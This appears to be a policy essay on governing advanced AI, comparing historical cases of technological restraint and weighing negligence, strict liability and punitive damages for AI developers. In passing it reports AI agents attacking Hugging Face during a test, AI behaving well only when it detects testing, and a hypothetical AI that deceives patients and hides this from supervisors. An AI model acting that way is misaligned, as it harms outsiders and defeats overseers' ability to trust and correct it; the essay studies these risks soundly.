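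In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Like Cowan, the article attributes light water's success largely to external factors, and it reports that light water still dominates among reactors under construction. This does not prove that gas-cooled reactors would have been safer or cheaper, because with increasing returns, the losing design never gets the years of use that would show how good it could have become. The case does show that a large early buyer can steer an industry without meaning to, since the Navy was choosing an engine for submarines.

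### Can incentives redirect invention?

Arthur suspected that the petrol car was another accidental winner. Steam cars were serious competitors in the 1890s, until one or two temporarily better petrol designs appeared and large manufacturers turned to petrol. A 1970 NASA study estimated that a steam car could match an ordinary car's weight and fuel cost. This is weak evidence about how steam cars would have developed, but petrol engines then received a century of improvement that their rivals did not.

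In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested whether prices could redirect an industry with such a history. They collected car industry firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, then compared each firm's inventions with the fuel prices it faced, including tax. Firms that faced higher prices tended to produce more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

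Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence in invention. Firms with a history of dirty patents tended to produce more of them, and firms also drew on what others around them had invented. This hinders a fuel tax at first, because most of the accumulated knowledge concerns engines, but helps it later, as each clean invention makes further ones more likely. The researchers used their results to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones.

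Patents measure what firms invent, not what drivers buy, so the findings cover only part of how a tax could lead to cleaner air. Still, they are much better evidence than the keyboard story because they come from many firms facing different prices. They also suggest a partial way around the Collingridge dilemma. A government that taxes fuel doesn't need to know whether batteries or hydrogen will turn out better, because the tax puts a price on the harm and leaves the choice to engineers. It does need to identify and measure the harm. Tax officials can count litres of petrol, but nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that an AI agent will escape its owner's control.

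### Where AI users can still switch

Typists' training, more than the machines themselves, locked the typewriter industry into one keyboard layout. In AI, too, the model may be the easiest part to replace. During the July 2026 emergency, Hugging Face's staff switched models when the commercial ones blocked their analysis. They were unusually skilled and working on a single task, so an ordinary business would find switching harder. Still, the example shows that users of one model are not tied to it the way a typist is tied to a keyboard after years of practice.

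Agents that run part of a company's daily operations are different, as Hendrycks warned. Staff connect them to accounts and other software, and write procedures that assume an agent will be there. The company may still be able to change suppliers, particularly if it keeps its records and instructions in a form that other models can use. Giving the work back to people is harder, because those who knew how to do it may have left or be out of practice. Competition between suppliers protects a customer against high prices, but it doesn't preserve those skills. It may even speed their loss, since a manager who can easily replace one agent with another has less reason to keep people who can do the work.

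If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will probably be slow to give it up too. A factory owner who had spent decades rearranging the building around electric motors could not quickly go back to steam.

Investing in a data centre commits its owner to AI in general more than to any one kind of AI. A data centre is expensive and lasts for years, but its chips can run many different models, so the owner can change models without rebuilding it. The owner still needs customers to keep using a lot of computing power, which is a reason to oppose rules that would reduce demand.

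If customers came to depend on a few models, a dangerous one would be harder to withdraw, because an order to stop using it would disrupt all its customers at once. OpenAI could shut down its research model quickly in July 2026 partly because no customers relied on it. A regulator who found the same fault in a model that handled payrolls and hospital bookings would have a much harder decision.

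## Have societies stopped or redirected a technology before?

Barnett and colleagues think countries give up only technologies they can replace or don't urgently need, a claim that Drago calls circular. Several researchers have collected cases that could help settle this, but the cases support different conclusions. Some societies delayed a technology and used it later. Others redirected their efforts towards something that did the same job with less harm, and a few abstained for good. A seven-month pause, for example, is evidence that people can delay a technology, but it gives little reason to think they could do without it for a century.

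### How researchers collected the cases

In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones to study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, as well as cases the group has not investigated, such as human genetic engineering.

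AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented research on it. One reason opponents give is that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but safety is hard to show without running experiments.

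*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases because it includes projects that people dropped for any reason, including cost and bureaucratic infighting. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they considered or began. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas has identified about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

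Both collections start from examples of restraint and omit technologies that people feared but built anyway, so neither can be used to calculate a success rate. Abandoning 160 technologies would be a success rate of 80% if people had been tempted to build 200, but less than 1% if they had been tempted to build 20,000.

The lists may also include technologies that were never very tempting. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries' short range would explain it at least as well. AI Impacts considers a similar problem the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. For example, infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more from an earlier vaccine, so it may have had little temptation to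 resist.

Other biases make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that armies built and forget the ones they didn't, and later assume a rejected technology could never have worked. Records of AI projects also omit some cases of restraint. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) drew cases from a public database of AI incidents by searching for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal". This search finds systems that caused controversy but misses those that companies dropped quietly, although a survey of practitioners fills part of that gap.

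We can't tell from the lists how often restraint succeeds, so they are most useful for studying how successful restraint worked, which requires looking closely at individual cases.

### Two pauses in genetics

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

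By 1973 other researchers had shown that bacteria could copy genes from a frog. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

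The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met lawyers, officials and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided to resume the experiments under strict rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976. The NIH began to relax them in late 1978. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from the millions that had been done.

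Berg and Singer were describing their own achievement, and Yi's account is less flattering. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method on behalf of two scientists who had both signed the letter, one of them from another university. In early 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers kept working with the results after discovering the breach, and only later destroyed them.

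The guidelines were mainly about the risk of putting unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA into bacteria. Genentech found a legal way around them by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, and it won the race to make insulin. Without anyone planning it, the guidelines had redirected the research towards a method that avoided the hazard they were written for.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes. In 1974 the researchers themselves had raised the alarm, and they reached an agreement before any entrenched opposition could form. Berg thought a similar conference would fail on issues involving economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict. AI developers had billions of dollars at stake well before governments began to discuss a pause.

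Scientists tried the Asilomar approach again when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it feasible to alter embryos. *Trust in Science* describes much the same sequence of informal discussions, a published call for a ban on some uses, and then a conference. This time not every scientist held back. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose DNA he had altered to try to make them immune to HIV. China charged him with illegal medical practice and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025).

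China had relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws, until it made creating genome-edited babies a specific crime in 2021. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned human genome editing by law, four banned it by guidelines, nine had ambiguous rules, and one restricted it without a ban. Many countries also forbid human cloning, and no case has been confirmed since Dolly, the cloned sheep, was born in 1996.

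The restraint on gene editing is now under commercial pressure. Undark (2026) reports that three start-ups had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting at least ten more years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions.

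If the procedure becomes safer, one of those three reasons will disappear. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos with a newer technique that has often outperformed earlier CRISPR methods. People who oppose gene-edited children on principle will still want a ban, but those who only wanted to wait until the procedure was safe may stop supporting one.

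### Weapons that states gave up

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 and forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report that the convention has 188 member states and that there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it came into force. They also note that the convention has no system for checking whether members comply.

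The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme in secret. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

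The convention is therefore better evidence that states can refrain from using a weapon than that they will refrain from making one. Generals had practical reasons not to use germs, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the strongest states had nuclear weapons to deter enemies. A ban on use would come too late for machines that might escape human control, because they could do harm before anyone put them to use. People in Sverdlovsk died although nobody had used a weapon, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

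In October 1995 states agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had made them standard equipment. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the US Army was developing a portable model. The treaty came into force in 1998 and forbids laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye. Armies have not adopted such weapons since.

The ban on blinding laser weapons forbids only the cruel practice of deliberately and permanently blinding people. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and disable sensors, even if a soldier is blinded by accident. They also kept plenty of other ways to defeat an enemy. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons cite this ban as a precedent, but they are asking armies to give up much more.

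### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

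Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

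The manufacturers' position made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, got a small part of its sales from them and could hope to sell the replacements. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. Some replacements were not ready when governments signed, but the prospect of a phase-out gave companies a reason to develop them, much as high fuel prices led car makers to patent cleaner engines. Some of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

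Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the increase without inspecting factories because the gas drifted to monitoring stations.

An earlier attempt at global control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. One lesson researchers draw for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem by giving poorer countries more time and money.

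### The cost of slowing nuclear power

Public opposition, government decisions and safety oversight all slowed nuclear power. Local opposition stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy stopped building plants while France continued. Germany decided on its final phase-out in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, and closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build.

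Opponents of regulation can make a strong case from this history. Coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have produced, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents. AI Impacts roughly estimates the losses from restraint at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, though in its own essay the group mentions tens of billions of dollars in some cases.

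The restrictions also slowed the learning that made plants cheaper. Until about 1970, the cost of a plant fell by a constant fraction each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled. If that fraction were 20%, a plant would cost 26% of its original price after six doublings, but 51% if construction stopped after three. Less experience kept nuclear power more expensive, and the expense became an argument for building fewer plants.

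AI Impacts suggests that regulators' incentives help explain how this could continue. People blame an official who approves a reactor that later fails, but nobody blames an official who rejects a safe reactor, even if the coal plant built instead shortens thousands of lives. The same imbalance could lead an AI regulator to block a system that would have found new medicines.

Regulation slowed nuclear power, but so did high interest rates, badly managed projects, weaker growth in demand and, later, cheap gas. Even so, nuclear power is strong evidence that caution can kill people, and anyone who proposes a restriction should estimate the harm of going without the technology. That estimate is easier to make for reactors than for AI, because officials could compare deaths from coal with deaths from reactors after decades of operation, whereas the harm they most want to prevent with AI has not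 happened yet.

### How advanced AI compares

The table compares the cases on features that made restraint easier or harder. The entries are judgements about each case at the time people were deciding what to do.

| Technology | Military or commercial value | Detecting violations | Substitutes | Actors | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Hard outside the laboratory | Safer methods | Few laboratories | Hypothetical |
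| Gene-edited children | Small so far | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening for most couples | Few skilled teams | High once a child is ill |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Very hard | Other weapons | Many states | High, but deniable |
| CFCs | Large, but replaceable | Fairly easy, from air samples | Good within years | Few large makers | Measurable |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | Easy once in use | Other weapons | Few armies | Obvious |
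| Nuclear power | Large | Very easy | Coal and gas | Few builders | Rare but dramatic |
| Advanced AI | Very large | Possible for big data centres, hard elsewhere | Narrower AI, for some tasks | Few leaders, many followers | Often hidden |

AI differs most from the other cases in its potential value. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that there are few if any historical examples of regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold. The closest may be the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but the machines spread anyway. But England was protecting its advantage over countries that wanted the machines, so its failure is weaker evidence about whether countries could restrain a technology they all feared.

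Investment in AI also pays off sooner. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Maas found that states gave up projects more readily when the payoff was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies have products to sell at every stage.

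The small number of leading developers and their need for large data centres are more encouraging. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan in which governments would track the production of AI chips, gather large clusters of them into monitored data centres and ban training above a set amount of computing. Inspectors could find the buildings as easily as they find reactors, but AI Impacts warns that they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. The plan would also restrict research into more capable systems and into training spread over many sites. Such research needs far less equipment, so enforcing those limits would be more like looking for a secret germ laboratory.

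Outsiders often can't see the harm either. OpenAI took months to tell some organisations that its agents had attacked them. A disaster that nobody hears about can't change public opinion the way Fukushima did, and opponents of nuclear power still cite that accident.

AI Impacts also considers how much cheating a rule can tolerate, a difficulty the table leaves out. If 5% of CFC production continues illegally, the ozone layer still gets most of the benefit. But a single AI system might cause a global disaster. If 20 developers act independently and each is 95% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is only 36%.

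The historical record supports delaying advanced AI more than permanently abstaining from it. States have mostly abstained from technologies they could do without, and few governments are likely to see AI that way. Redirection worked for CFCs because other chemicals could replace them in refrigerators. Narrower AI systems might similarly replace general ones for some purposes, such as finding drugs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt that would leave these narrower systems available. The halt would end once people had good reason to believe that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

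A delay like that needs a way to tell when it is safe to end. The biologists of 1975 could test bacteria in sealed laboratories and relax the rules as they learned more, which they began doing within four years. Nobody yet has an equally trustworthy test for an AI system, which may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

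## How does liability change what a developer does?

Without a trustworthy safety test, a regulator can't easily tell a developer which precautions to take, but a court can still make the developer pay for harm. How careful the developer is then depends on the liability rule, whether the developer expects victims to sue, and whether it could pay them if they won.

Courts mostly choose between two rules from tort law, which covers lawsuits over wrongs other than broken contracts. Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was.

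### How much care is reasonable?

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly to blame and explained why with a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

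cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

Most precautions make an accident less likely but don't rule it out, so economists compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a new AI agent could do $100 million of harm to outsiders, and each week of testing costs its developer $1 million.

| Weeks of testing | Cost of testing | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
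|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
| 2 | $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $3 million | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |

The second week costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm, so reasonable care includes it. A third week would cost another $1 million and prevent only $500,000. Under negligence, a developer that tests for two weeks spends $2 million and owes nothing if harm follows. If it stops after one week, it saves $1 million but faces $6 million in expected damages. Under strict liability, it bears the total in the last column, which is lowest at two weeks. A developer that can afford to pay for the harm therefore takes the same care under either rule.

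Negligence works this well only if the court knows the numbers in the table. A victim usually has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Weil infers that negligence would only require developers to follow established practice, whereas strict liability would give them a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet know about.

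In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends the negligence standard but would make negligence easier to prove. Under this proposal, a jury could infer negligence without further evidence when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would spare victims an expensive search through a company's files. It would do less to encourage new precautions, because a developer could still defend itself by showing that it had followed the best current practice.

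### Deciding whether to take the risk at all

Two weeks of testing costs the developer $2 million and leaves $4 million of expected harm. Suppose the release would earn the developer $5 million before the cost of testing. Under negligence, outsiders bear the remaining harm, so the developer keeps $3 million and goes ahead, even though testing and harm together cost society $6 million, more than the release earns. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the full $6 million, so it would cancel the release.

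*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the standard source for this argument, which concerns how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it. Gabriel Weil illustrated it with driving in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether someone travelling alone needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have built a narrower AI system instead of a general one.

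Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates the courts. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and doubts that a jury would sympathise with that defence.

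A jury might well condemn a company for releasing an agent it knew was very dangerous. It is much less likely to condemn the release in the example, where the developer did all the worthwhile testing and society lost a net $1 million. Strict liability also affects ordinary decisions like this one, which companies make far more often.

Strict liability can also stop releases that should go ahead. If the same release gave outsiders $3 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, it would be worth $8 million to society and cost $6 million, but the developer would still cancel it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever somebody misuses an answer will train the model to refuse too often, and people with good reasons for asking won't get answers.

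Weil would pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and still charge the developer for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the developer trains the model to answer a particular question, because the company would get the money either way. Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing than Weil's for everyday products, since no official could set a subsidy for each kind of answer. It is less convincing for rare decisions with very large risks, such as whether to run a dangerous test with the usual safeguards off, because an official could assess those one at a time.

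### When does liability work better than regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had, on the whole, chosen sensibly between them. For AI, some of these points favor liability and others favor regulation.

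AI developers know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But the warnings that OpenAI missed in 2026 show that a developer may still know too little. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also warns that the companies keenest to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. A developer that estimates a 1-in-1,000 risk at one in a million will value a precaution against it at a thousandth of its true worth, whatever the liability rule.

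Liability can even discourage a company from learning more about a risk. A developer that investigates one creates documents that a victim's lawyers can use to show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI, because the public depends on developers to discover the dangers. Liability can also distort decisions because victims must prove who caused the harm. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it keeps no record of how people use it, and the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show that the model was involved. A developer that worries only about lawsuits may therefore prefer to release a model this way, even though it is riskier.

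Many victims would never sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that an AI system helped the thief, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Some organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked learned of it only months later. If victims of a certain kind of harm win compensation in one case out of ten, the developer pays $1 million for every $10 million of harm. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky long ago proposed multiplying each award by ten in such a case, but Weil told AXRP that courts have not adopted the idea.

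Liability's cost advantage over regulation matters less for AI than for most activities. Liability is normally cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must also visit companies that would never have caused one. But there are only a handful of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), so a government could inspect them all fairly cheaply. A trial about why a model misbehaved would require expensive experts on both sides.

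Shavell's second 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows mathematically that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Two developers might look alike to a regulator even though one should test for four weeks and the other for one. Requiring two weeks from both would be too little for the first and too much for the second. The regulator could instead set a lower minimum and rely on liability to push the riskier developer beyond it. A developer that expected to avoid paying for harm would still have to meet the minimum.

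### When the harm is larger than the company

Shavell's remaining point, the ability to pay, is the most serious problem with relying on liability to prevent catastrophe. A company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company or person judgment-proof if they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, which leaves them no financial reason to worry about the part they couldn't pay for.

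Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets plans to release a system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million would halve that chance, to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving for society is:

0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

The precaution is therefore worth ten times its cost. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected saving is:

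0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million

The company would be spending $50 million to save $5 million. Strict liability would persuade a company to spend that much only if it had at least $100 billion to lose. Some technology companies are worth more than that, but much of a company's value is based on what investors expect it to earn in future, and that value would shrink quickly after a catastrophe.

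People who can't pay for the harm they cause also take part in dangerous activities too often, as Shavell (2005) explains. Without the precaution, the expected harm from the release is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million. If the release would earn $300 million, the developer would expect to profit from it, even though the expected harm to society far exceeds those earnings.

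Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a bankrupt company gains nothing from having been careful, whereas under negligence a careful company might keep everything. In the example, reasonable care clearly includes the precaution, so a developer that took it would owe nothing even after a catastrophe. The precaution would therefore remove the whole $10 million expected loss instead of half of it, but $10 million is still only a fifth of what the precaution costs. A company with $50 billion to lose would have enough reason to take the precaution under negligence, which is an improvement but doesn't solve the problem.

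Economists also disagree about whether negligence always leads to more care here. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence leads to more care when care takes effort, but strict liability leads to more when care costs money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that negligence may produce less care. One reason is that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care to its victims anyway, which acts as a small discount on precautions under strict liability. In the example, the discount is worth about $25,000, so it makes no practical difference to a rare catastrophe.

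A company that has already done enormous harm may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer waiting for a trial that will probably bankrupt it. Its owners have little left to lose, so they may gamble on quickly releasing a more powerful system, hoping to earn enough to save the company.

One response is to allow a dangerous activity only to those who could pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell analyses such minimum asset requirements. Hardly any company could pay for a harm of $1 trillion, though, so a requirement set that high would amount to a ban.

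### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while they can still pay. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, on top of compensation for the victim's loss. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, the court would add the expected cost of the disaster the developer risked.

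In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. Few people volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures patients into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each patient would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

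That award is high enough only if the company could have been sure that an incident of this kind would happen. If the chance was 20%, the company would have expected to pay $400 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a more general formula for each victim's award:

punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

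N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the victim's own compensation. CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury relates to the catastrophic risk. If CT accounts for the chance that no compensable incident will occur, the formula makes the developer's expected payment equal to the risk it imposed.

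In the earlier example, N is $1 billion. If smaller incidents related to the catastrophe have a 20% chance of happening, the total award must be $1 billion / 0.2 = $5 billion. The developer can pay that, and now has a strong reason to take the $50 million precaution. The precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe and therefore the award, saving the developer $500 million in expected payments, the same amount it saves society.

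The remedy stops working if smaller incidents are unlikely. The table assumes that the precaution halves the catastrophic risk without affecting the smaller incidents, and that the developer can pay at most $10 billion.

| Chance of a related smaller incident | Award without the precaution | Award with the precaution | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
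| 10% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 8% | $12.5 billion | $6.25 billion | $300 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $10 billion | none |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion | none |

At 1%, the award is $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it. Either would bankrupt the developer, so it gains nothing by taking the precaution. The prospect of punitive damages raises its expected payment to $100 million, ten times what it would be if the developer had to pay only after a catastrophe. The release would earn $300 million, so the developer would still go ahead.

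Such awards would require a change in the law, because American law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the awards would have to be available without either. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make this change, and also wants legislatures to require developers to carry insurance.

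### Would the awards reduce the risk of catastrophe?

A developer might focus on preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. For example, it could stop its system from contacting patients without making the system more honest. Weil acknowledges this problem and relies on the last part of the formula to address it. Courts would award the most when the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large one. An injury counts fully if halving the expected harm to patients would also halve the risk of catastrophe, but only a fifth as much if it would reduce that risk by 10%.

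The formula provides a second defence. If a developer cuts the chance of a small incident from 20% to 10% without reducing the risk of catastrophe, the award for that incident doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion, and the developer's expected payment stays at $1 billion. This defence fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer can pay at most $10 billion, cutting the chance from 10% to 1% lowers its expected payment to $100 million, while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. A company with limited assets therefore has good reason to prevent the small incidents that would serve as warnings.

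Critics also doubt that a court could estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if unstated, and that a jury, unlike a regulator, would make its estimate after learning how the system failed. Specialists could help by testing whether the system was able to cause a particular kind of disaster and how likely it was to try. Weil told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low and developers expect to pay an amount that roughly matches the risks they take.

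That would be reassuring if each developer faced hundreds of such trials, but a developer may face only one or two. In the example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would award $50 million instead of $5 billion. A regulator could also manage with a rougher estimate, because to decide whether to require the $50 million precaution, it needs to know only whether the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, the point where the precaution becomes worth its cost. Weil is right, however, that the regulator must first know that the precaution exists and works, which a jury doesn't need to know to set damages.

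A catastrophe that comes without warning is the hardest kind to deter through liability. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that expects to pay for near misses may take enough care to avoid them, so the proposal can work even if few accidents happen. But the developer must believe that near misses are likely. Weil concedes that liability can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents, and that others would need a different policy.

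Weil told AXRP that a dangerous system might reveal itself early in several ways. Its only goal might be to finish one task, giving it no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, or it might try to seize computers and money and fail. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do limited harm in public before they are able to do much worse. The attack is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because a system better at hiding its behaviour would give fewer warnings. Near-miss damages would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

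### Should liability lead or fill the gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues began the exchange in May 2024 by endorsing tort law as a stopgap until governments regulated AI, and as a supplement afterwards. Courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and a company would find it harder to win over many courts than a single regulator. But lawsuits can take years, most end in a settlement that sets no precedent, and none can make a company pay more than it has. If forced to choose between the two, Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation.

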